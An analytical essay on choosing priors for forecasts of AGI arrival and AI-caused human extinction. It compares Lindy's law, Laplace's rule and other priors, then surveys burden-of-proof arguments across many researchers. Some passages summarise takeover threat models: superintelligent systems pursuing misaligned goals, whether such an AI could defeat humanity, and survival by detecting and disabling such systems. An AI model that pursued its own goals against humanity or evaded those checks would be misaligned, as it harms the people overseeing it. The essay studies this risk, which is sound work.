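| Reference class of megafauna genera | Share lost after humans arrived | Freitas-Groff's figure | 67% |

Lindy's law alone gives 0.05%, 12% and 55% for the same century. Laplace's rule gives almost the same figures. For the years since 1945, for example, it gives 100/182, which is also 55%.

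The estimates from the two reference classes are further apart, but they rest on different assumptions. The 67% applies only if superhuman AGI arrives soon and does to us what humans did to large animals, while the 0.0003% applies only if no human invention has added to the natural risk.

### A first success after 70 years of failure

| Prior | Calculation | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|---|
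| Lindy's law | 10/80 | 12.5% |
| Laplace's rule, by months | 120/961 | 12.5% |
| Laplace's rule, by years | 10/81 | 12.3% |
| Laplace's rule, by decades | 1/9 | 11.1% |
| Jeffreys prior, by years | 1 minus the product of ten yearly chances of failure | 6.4% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 10/379 | 2.6% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 10/1,079 | 0.9% |
| Laplace's rule, with half the prior on "never" | 1/72 × 10/81 | 0.2% |

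Laplace's rule and Lindy's law nearly agree because their formulas are almost the same. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + 1 + m) of a success within the next m trials, and Lindy's law gives m/(n + m). The extra 1 hardly matters after 70 years. Ord describes Laplace's rule as the exact counterpart of Lindy's law for separate trials instead of continuous time. Citing both in support of a 12% forecast therefore counts one assumption twice.

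The two rules differ noticeably only when the record is short. After one year without success, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of success in the next year, and Lindy's law gives 1/2.

### One law, three conflicting forecasts

Lindy's law favors the continuation of whatever process a person applies it to.

| Process | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting ten more years | Chance of lasting 100 more years |
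|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress, since 2019 | 7 years | 41% | 7% |
| Absence of AGI, since 1956 | 70 years | 87.5% | 41% |
| Human survival | 200,000 years | 99.995% | 99.95% |

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applied the law to AI progress and asked sceptics why they expected progress to stop sooner than the law predicts. A sceptic could instead apply the law to the absence of AGI and ask why that absence should end so soon.

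These forecasts can contradict each other. The law gives a 41% chance of ten more years of rapid progress but only a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2036, which is inconsistent if that progress would certainly produce AGI. To accept both figures, a person must believe that ten more years of progress has at most a 30% chance of producing AGI.

Over the next century, the law gives a 59% chance of AGI and, when applied to the record of human survival, a 0.05% chance of human extinction. If both are right, the chance of extinction in that period, given that AGI arrives, is at most about 1 in 1,200. This low figure comes entirely from applying one formula to two records of different lengths, so it provides no evidence about whether AGI is safe.

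Lindy's law is a rule for people who know nothing about a process except its age. Someone who knows that AI progress could produce AGI, and that AGI could threaten human survival, knows more than that. They can apply the law to one of these three processes and work out the others from how they are connected, but the law doesn't determine which process to start from.

### Which choices change the answer most

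The next table changes one choice at a time and compares the resulting odds. Its order follows the column for extinction.

| Choice | Alternatives for extinction | Ratio of odds | Alternatives for a first success | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Mass extinctions or megafauna genera | 600,000 | First-trial probability of 1/3,000 or 1/50 | 26 |
| Description of the event | Extinction or the death of 1% of people | 13,000 | An advance as large as that of 1967 or that of 2024 | 30 |
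| Start date | 200,000 years ago or 1945 | 2,500 | 1956 or 2012 | 5 |
| Clock | Years or births | 280 | Years or researcher-years | 13 |
| Averaging rule | Geometric or arithmetic mean | 120 | Geometric or arithmetic mean | 1.5 |
| Mathematical form | Jeffreys or Laplace | 2 | Jeffreys or Laplace | 2 |

The choice of reference class and the description of the event have the largest effects on the answers to both questions. They are hard to separate, because the description determines which past cases seem similar. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2% a year. Over a century, these rates imply an 87% chance of the smaller catastrophe and an 18% chance of the larger one. Both are far above the 0.05% for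 extinction, so saying that "catastrophe" is likely conveys very little without specifying how severe it would be.

The description matters for technology too. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models. Lindy's law gives an 83% chance that an advance as large as the reasoning methods of 2024 will come within ten years, but a 14% chance for one as large as the multi-layer neural network, which he dates to 1967. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs one more advance must therefore decide how large it has to be.

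Suppose we measure time in AI researcher-years, and the total keeps growing at 11% a year, the rate at which Davidson assumed the number of AI researchers would grow until 2036. In ten years the total will be 2.8 times as large, so Lindy's law gives a 65% chance of success. But as long as that growth continues, the chance for the next ten years stays at 65% after any number of failures, which is why Davidson rejected this way of measuring time.

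How much the choice of averaging rule matters depends on the period. In Freitas-Groff's study, the odds from the two overall means differ by a factor of almost 150 for the first ten years after superhuman AGI, 120 for the first 50 years, and 40 for the AGI's whole lifetime. For the second question, the two rules give means of 5.6% and 3.8% across four yearly priors (Laplace, Jeffreys, 1/300 and 1/1,000).

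The prior's mathematical form ranks last only because the table compares Laplace with Jeffreys. The form matters a great deal when it changes how much weight goes to chances near zero. Putting half the prior on "never" divides the odds of a first success by 82, more than any other choice in that column. A contributor to the online discussion *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that spreading belief evenly over an event's probability, instead of its odds or log odds, is arbitrary. An even spread over the log odds is the Haldane prior, which gives no chance of success after a run of failures.

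### Letting the record reweight the priors

Someone who cannot choose between priors can mix them and update the weight on each using the observed record, as Davidson did for AGI. The table shows this for the second question, starting with equal weights on four priors.

| Prior | Chance it gave to 70 failures | Weight afterwards | Forecast for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% |
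| Jeffreys prior | 6.7% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 81% | 44% | 2.6% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 93% | 51% | 0.9% |

With the new weights, the combined forecast is 2.0%, compared with 5.6% if the weights stay equal.

Reweighting also lowers the 55% chance of extinction, because the prior behind it made humanity's survival so far very unlikely. In 1946, when nuclear weapons were one year old, Lindy's law would have given humanity a 1.2% chance of surviving until 2026. Suppose that in 1945 someone had put equal weight on Laplace's rule and on a first-trial probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. After 81 years of survival, Laplace's rule would keep only 1.2% of the weight, and the combined chance of extinction over the next century would be 1.6%, compared with 28% if the weights had stayed equal.

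This is an improvement, but the result still depends on which priors we include. A record containing only failures always favors the most pessimistic prior in the mixture. If we add "never" to the four priors for the second question and give all five equal starting weight, the forecast falls from 2.0% to 1.3%, and "never" ends up with 35% of the weight.

Another problem is that the weight of Laplace's rule in a mixture depends on the unit of time. The rule gives 70 years of failure a chance of 1 in 71 if we count years, 1 in 841 if we count months, and about 1 in 25,600 if we count days. Its forecast for the next ten years is about 12% in each case, but smaller units give it less weight. Lindy's law is the limit of Laplace's rule as the unit shrinks to zero, so it would lose all its weight immediately. To keep it in the mixture, a person has to choose a shortest possible wait, and this arbitrary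 choice determines its weight.

### Demanding the same answer in every unit

Another remedy is to accept only priors that give the same answer whether time is measured in years, months or days. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, assumed that events occur at an unknown average rate λ, and looked for a prior over λ that keeps the same form when the unit of time changes. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does. But if no event has happened yet, this prior implies that none ever will. They fixed this by adding one imagined success, which produces Lindy's law.

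Nothing about units requires the imagined success to count as exactly one. If we add v successes instead, the chance that a record of T years without an event will last t more years is

(T/(T + t))^v

This formula gives the same answer in any unit, whatever the value of v.

| Imagined successes | First success within ten years, after 70 years | Extinction within 100 years, counting from 1945 |
|---|---|---|
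| 1 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 8% |

Requiring the same answer in every unit therefore determines the form of the formula but not the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions fit the years since 1945 fairly well.

The rule is more useful once some events have happened. Using three major earthquakes in Chile since 2010, Sevilla and Erdil calculated a 62% chance of another by 2030, compared with 76% under Laplace's rule applied by month. Using 14 earthquakes since 1906, they calculated 56%, compared with about 60% under Laplace's rule applied by year.

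In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) explains that the same demand leads to Gott's prior for lifespans, and that this prior suits only someone who knows nothing about the relevant timescale. He imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas 30 minutes after it starts. The prisoner wakes to find that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's formula gives a 2/3 chance of at least ten more minutes before the gas is released, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. For a stranger on her 50th birthday, the formula gives a 1/3 chance of living past 150.

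We know something about the timescales of AGI and human extinction, though nobody knows them that precisely. Mammal species often last around a million years, and ambitious research projects often take decades. A person who uses this knowledge to choose a first-trial probability, as Davidson did, does not need a prior that treats all timescales alike.

### Scoring priors on past technologies

Forecasters could also test which priors would have worked in the past. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) describes a method called hindcasting. The researchers pick a past date, make a forecast using only data from the preceding years, and compare the forecast with what happened. They repeat this for many technologies and dates. Because many of the forecast errors are correlated, they also run the procedure on simulated data to learn how large an error chance alone would produce.

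To score ignorance priors this way, we would need a list of research projects with their start dates and outcomes. The table shows how much a single project would count for or against two of the priors.

| Outcome of the project | Chance under Laplace's rule | Chance with a first-trial probability of 1/300 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in year 5 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 308 | 10 for Laplace |
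| Success in year 75 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 467 | 12 for 1/300 |
| No success after 70 years | 1 in 71 | 81% | 58 for 1/300 |

Two quick successes would outweigh one project that is still unfinished after 70 years. Which prior scores best therefore depends on whether the list includes many modest projects that finished quickly, and on how many failures its compilers found. People tend to remember the projects that worked, like the 11 on Davidson's list. Scoring shifts the argument from priors to reference classes. This is still progress, because critics can inspect a list of projects and add the missing ones, though for human extinction the only available list is of other species.

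### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this limited, a person should not settle on a single probability. Someone who agrees could report the whole range that the priors produce, which is 0.2% to 12.5% for a first success within ten years.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never hold a range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It seems natural to say that the chance of more toothpaste next is between 10% and 80%. Suppose someone with a range like this for some claim is offered two bets, one immediately after the other, and knows about both in advance.

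- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability will always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some probabilities and bad at others. If they may refuse any such bet, they may refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5.

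Elga considers several rules that would prevent someone from refusing both bets. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then they would bet just as if they had a single probability of 45%. They could narrow their range after refusing A, but refusing a bet gives them no new evidence about toothpaste. Or they could forbid themselves from refusing B after refusing A. Elga objects that B offers the same payoffs whether or not A came first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

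Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion, and notes that single probabilities have their own serious difficulties representing agnosticism.

A commenter on *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an online post about Elga's paper, argued that someone who knows both bets are coming should compare four options: taking A, B, both or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither whatever happens, so they can rule out taking neither without estimating any probability. The post's author answered with several objections written by the AI model Claude, including that once the person has refused A, only the choice about B remains, and their range of probabilities still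 allows them to refuse it. The commenter had already argued that a rational person who planned to take B would not change their mind without new information.

The commenter's answer seems adequate for someone who makes both decisions and can keep to a plan. It is less helpful to a government whose departments decide separately. One department might reject a precaution because AGI could be far away, and another might reject a long-term investment because AGI could be near. If doing both would have left the government better off whether AGI was near or far, it has made the mistake Elga describes.

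Ord, in *Writing*, instead recommends responding to deep uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive with a single, very broad probability distribution over the possible dates. This avoids Elga's objection, because even a very broad distribution gives one definite probability of arrival by 2036. But for the same reason, anyone who uses such a distribution still has to choose a prior.

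## Who has to justify the default prior

People who start from different priors often assign each other the burden of proof. In 2026 Scott Alexander placed it on anyone who expects AI progress to level off soon. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman placed it on anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Neither demand settles which prior to use, partly because "burden of proof" can mean three things.

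### Three burdens

Anyone who states a probability should be able to say what supports it, whether it is 0.1% or 50%. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance also gives safety a 99.9% chance, which is a confident claim.

In a debate, the burden of proof is a convention about who has to persuade whom. A speaker who argues badly for a motion will lose, but the motion may still be true. Someone who starts at 1% and hears a poor argument for catastrophe should stay near 1% because their prior was low, not because the argument failed. Its failure is evidence against catastrophe only if we would expect a better argument if the danger were real. If people would find a good argument 80% of the time when a danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, failing to find one gives a Bayes factor of 3 against the danger being real.

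Justifying an action is different from justifying a probability, because it also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal. Similarly, a government can justify restricting AI without believing that catastrophe is likely, or leaving it alone without believing that it is safe.

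We can test any rule about who bears the burden of proof by applying it to the opposite claim, or to another technology, and asking whether the rule's supporters would still accept the result.

### When a probability justifies an action

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if

p > C/(r × L)

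The table uses invented costs and effects to show how much this threshold can vary. L is $8 quadrillion, or 8 billion lives at $1 million each.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Testing and emergency planning | $100 billion | 5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| A long pause that every major country joins | $20 trillion | 20% | 1.25% |
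| The same pause if other countries carry on | $20 trillion | 1% | 25% |

Two people who put the risk at 1 in 600 and 1 in 10 should both pay for the research and the testing and reject the pause that other countries ignore, so they disagree only about the joint pause.

The result depends on r as much as on p. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that policymakers can't tell from a probability of doom what a given policy would change. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing.

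*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an online essay, argues that we should take precautions if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving. If such technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.1%, which is enough to justify the first two precautions in the table but not either pause.

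The thresholds also depend on whose lives count. If the loss includes 100 trillion future people, valued at the same rate, every threshold falls by a factor of about 12,500, and the joint pause requires a probability of only one in a million. It then hardly matters whether someone starts at 0.1% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

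Some people prefer a precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the principle's advice depends on whether decision-makers consider one choice or many. Suppose a regulator bans anything with at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI system adds 0.01%. No single system reaches the limit, but 1,000 of them carry a combined risk of 9.5%. The expected-cost rule avoids this problem by counting the risk each system adds, however small. With the values in the table, a 0.01% risk has an expected cost of $800 billion, so a system would need benefits worth more than that.

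### The case for starting low

Many sceptics say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but this doesn't tell us which claims are extraordinary. The online discussion *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* concerns an attempt to derive AI catastrophe from five simple axioms, one of which is that AI gets better and never worse. One commenter objected that, by this standard, no claim would seem extraordinary to the person making it, and that many people would dispute the axioms.

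Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, described the disagreement over starting points in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. Some people who worry about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. He thought that asking this assumes a prior near 50%, which evidence would then have to lower. He and others seemed to start with a low prior and wait for arguments to raise it. He expected estimates to stay far apart because the available arguments are too weak to move anyone very far.

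Garfinkel also explained why a person might reasonably worry about AI while expecting to look too worried in hindsight. He imagined two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never paying out. The first has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays out. The second has no markings, so the player's estimate stays at 10%. Climate change is like the first machine because scientists have tested models of it, while AI is more like the second.

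His 10% was only for the most plausible proposed dangers, such as overpopulation as it appeared to newcomers in the 1960s and 1970s. A commenter thought even that was too high. If closer study would lower 99% of such worries to a 1% risk and raise the rest to certainty, the right starting probability is

(0.99 × 1%) + (0.01 × 100%) = 2%

Another commenter thought 50% might be a reasonable starting point if we assume that people will build AI more powerful than humans. Garfinkel, who starts from a low probability, would presumably want an argument for 50%. But 2% needs an argument too, since it depends on a guess about how often such worries turn out to be justified.

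Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a low starting point is mainly about government action. In their view, a government that respects individual liberty needs better grounds for a restriction than disputed beliefs, which some citizens may sensibly refuse to share. They include every published estimate of extinction risk from AI among these beliefs, partly because they think the event has no reference class. They therefore expect people who want restrictions to justify their numbers, and say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

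They also doubt that forecasters can justify a small probability by pointing to their record. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chances of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better. Someone who rates every one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore keep an excellent reputation. This weakens the case for trusting high estimates, but it also means a good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster's one-in-a-million figure is right.

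Narayanan and Kapoor's principle leads to a different answer when applied to AI companies. A company that builds a very powerful system exposes everyone to whatever risk that system carries, and reasonable people can reject the belief that this risk is negligible. Governments generally require a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but let companies release new spreadsheet programs without approval. Whether AI should be treated like a drug or a spreadsheet program depends on how dangerous it is, but the burden of proof was supposed to help answer that question.

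Another reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor also say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and asked how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the reader wanted policies that also help if it is high.

### The case for starting higher

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that the arrival of transformative AI this century is less extraordinary than it sounds. He meant AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He had at first found such forecasts too wild to believe. He suggested that people usually react this way when some simple way of looking at a claim makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good reasons to think a startup will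 be the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any become Google.

One such view is that few centuries can be the most important in history. Karnofsky gave this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, whereas a prior like MacAskill's can be below 1 in 10 million. But Karnofsky thought that if humans ever establish a stable, galaxy-wide civilization, they will plausibly do so within 1,000 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. Raising that prior to his estimate requires a Bayes factor between 176 and 428. That is still demanding, and he looked for more evidence in the unusual speed of recent economic growth and in how recently people began working on AI.

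He also compared his forecasts with Davidson's. The last column shows how strong the remaining evidence must be to move someone from Davidson's figure to his.

| Arrival by | Davidson | Karnofsky | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Testing the opposite claim makes his argument look stronger. Someone who starts from Davidson's 20% and ends up 99% sure that this AI will not arrive by 2100 needs a Bayes factor of 25 against it, about three times what Karnofsky needs in favour. But if both start from 2%, the sceptic needs a factor of only 2 and Karnofsky needs 98. Each side's burden depends on the prior, so they can't use the burden to choose the prior.

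The argument from recent effort also applies to other technologies. Physicists have been trying to build fusion power plants for less than a century too, so success this century shouldn't surprise us. Karnofsky's argument makes it hard to dismiss transformative AI as absurd, but it gives no reason to think AI will arrive before fusion power. It also has no bearing on whether either would be dangerous.

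Karnofsky also answered the common objection that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. He replied that expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so there was no long series of failed forecasts to correct for. Another common objection is that the economy doesn't change that fast. He found this reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of arrival by 2036. But growth has mostly accelerated over all of economic history, and one projection of that pattern gave explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

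In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander demands that people who expect a plateau offer a model or explain why they reject Lindy's law. The same objection about the economy applies to this demand. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and Lindy's law gives that pattern a 73% chance (200/274) of lasting until 2100. If advanced AI would cause explosive growth, people who expect such AI this century also have to explain why they reject the law. One answer is Karnofsky's longer history of accelerating growth. Sceptics can likewise answer Alexander by explaining why AI progress will slow.

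### Catastrophe as the default outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares treat catastrophe as the default outcome of building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in every area. They helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger. *The Problem* predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue their own goals, that these goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous.

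"Default" here means what happens unless someone prevents it, which is different from a prior. The default outcome of untreated rabies is death, but a doctor's prior that a patient with a headache has rabies is tiny. If someone gives a 20% chance that people will build superintelligence with current methods, and a 90% chance of extinction if they do, the risk by this route is 18%. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe, so they do not treat it as certain.

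The 90% is also a conclusion from arguments, so it needs support like any other posterior. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence needed to support its title. They have an interest in the answer, since they run an AI company and write that their critics accuse them of destroying the world, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

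We can compare superintelligence to a passenger jet. If engineers had tried to build a jet in 1903 with what they knew then, everyone aboard would probably have died. We can infer little from this about the safety of air travel today, because engineers learned from many smaller failures before they built jets. The comparison fails if the first superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know from weaker AI systems, which is part of Lawfare's third question.

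Some people also argue that catastrophe is the default because far more possible goals would be bad for us than good. *Counting arguments and AI*, an online essay, tests a related kind of argument on a phone's autocorrect. A phone can't check every possible correction, but autocorrect still works much better than chance because it doesn't search that way. Training doesn't choose an AI's goals at random either. To turn the number of bad goals into a probability, we would need to know which goals training favors.

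### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask, as Soares did, what would have to be true for humanity to survive. In their scheme, survival can happen in four ways:

- Technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
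- We can reliably detect and disable the systems that do.

The risk of catastrophe is the product of the chances that each of these four fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, the risk is 6.25%. If each is 90%, the risk is about 66%.

Vredenburgh thinks this approach shifts the burden of proof onto people who are confident that we will survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung instead concludes that neither side may treat its view as true until someone proves otherwise. He also points out that people can overlook ways to survive as well as ways to die. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if none of them shares our goals.

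Dung therefore suggests listing both the routes to catastrophe and the ways to survive. Adding up the probabilities of the routes gives a lower bound on the risk, because the list will leave some out. Multiplying the probabilities that each way to survive fails gives an upper bound, because that list will also be incomplete. If the probabilities of the routes add up to 5%, and each of four ways to survive has an 80% chance of failing, the risk is between 5% and 41%. These bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least some of those probabilities are wrong.

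### Whether uncertainty favors safety

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected this style of argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He pointed out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He concluded that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

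Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that we can't go from having no idea what will happen to believing that things will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered three ways to fill the gap in Cowen's argument. One was that Cowen might mean we should start from a very low base rate because things rarely kill humanity. But Alexander could name one base rate near 0%, from about a hundred major inventions that didn't kill us, and another near 100%, from about a dozen times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.

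Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, which would give it a 1% chance. Alexander objected that anyone could lower the risk from the starship in the same way by inventing more stories about friendly aliens. Finally, Cowen might mean that we should assume the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compared this to doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, before anyone had done a study.

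Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive also test Cowen's rule that every specific scenario is unlikely. Under that rule, each way to survive is unlikely too. If each has a 10% chance, assuming the others have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 66%. Cowen would surely reject that result, but his rule supports it as well as it supports a low chance of catastrophe.

Cowen also warned that the longer people talk about the future, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how things might go wrong than how they might go well. The eight-week debate that Rosenberg and colleagues ran is some evidence against this, since the concerned participants ended it slightly less worried and the sceptics hardly changed their views.

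Cowen's argument is more persuasive as an argument about what to do. He thought that the stability of recent decades would end regardless of what we did about AI, and that AI could help with other existential risks. Suppose that going ahead carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that holding back carries a 4% risk from dangers that AI would have helped us avoid. Holding back then reduces the total risk by only one percentage point, which may not be worth what we would give up. This argument doesn't require the risk from AI to be tiny, but it does require estimates of both risks, which a radical agnostic has given up on making.

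### When 50% is the right default

Alexander thinks that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses two made-up words. He gave AI a 33% chance of causing human extinction, so he evidently didn't think we were that ignorant about AI.

A prior of 50% is clearly correct in at least one case. Suppose someone writes a claim about AI on a card, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to replace it with its negation, and hides the card from us. Whatever the original claim was, the statement on the card has a 50% chance of being true. Once we read the card, we know which version we have and what its words mean, so we lose the reason for treating both versions alike.

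People who understand a claim can see how it relates to other claims. If we gave 50% each to AI causing extinction, AI leading to a long and happy future, and people never building advanced AI, the probabilities would add up to 150%, even though at most one of these can happen. At least one probability must be lower, and we can't determine which from ignorance alone.

The commenter who suggested starting from 50% argued that creating something more powerful than ourselves looks dangerous, which is a better reason than ignorance. We can test that reason on past technologies. Freitas-Groff's count implies that about seven past inventions would have seemed as threatening as some emerging technologies do now. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving all seven was 1 in 128. Someone who still starts from 50% for AI has to explain why AI differs from those inventions.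 They can reply that none of the inventions could make plans or outthink us. This is a serious reply, but it is an argument about AI that a sceptic can dispute.

### Statements from late 2026

The argument over who has to justify their prior became much more public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, which is a reason to pay attention to misuse but doesn't make extinction less likely.

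Klainerman (2026) lists other estimates from the same period in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Because these estimates differ in time frame and conditions, their average would mean very little.

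Klainerman calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill us all. This would be fair criticism of someone who claimed to be certain without good reason, but a person who gives extinction a 10% chance expects humanity to survive. To show that 10% is too high, Klainerman would need a reason to prefer a lower number.

His main reason is that nobody has explained how AI could keep improving itself without human help. Today's systems pursue objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would have led a system to discover calculus or evolution. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Scientists have made many of the parts over 70 years, but they are still far from assembling a living cell from simple chemicals.

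We can apply Klainerman's demand to something AI has already done. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few people in 2020 could have explained how a system trained to predict text would lead to that result, but this was poor evidence that it wouldn't happen. Klainerman can answer that proving a theorem is easier than inventing a new theory. But he also expects humans to supply the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future, and that forecast needs as much support as the one he criticizes.

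In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a more useful approach to self-improvement. They doubt the assumptions behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but they take the possibility seriously and want to test it. In their first trials, which tested whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

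A test like this lets both sides commit to predictions in advance. Suppose someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon gives a 60% chance that reviewers will accept such papers within a year, and a skeptic gives 10%. Acceptance would be a Bayes factor of 6 in favor of the first person's view, and rejection would be a factor of 2.25 in favor of the skeptic's. They can agree on these factors without agreeing on a prior or on who has the burden of proof.

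Kapoor and colleagues also want to combine many defenses against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. Some of these measures are probably cheap enough to be worthwhile even for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 600. A long international pause would cost far more, and people who agree about its costs and effects could still disagree on whether to support it because they started from different priors.
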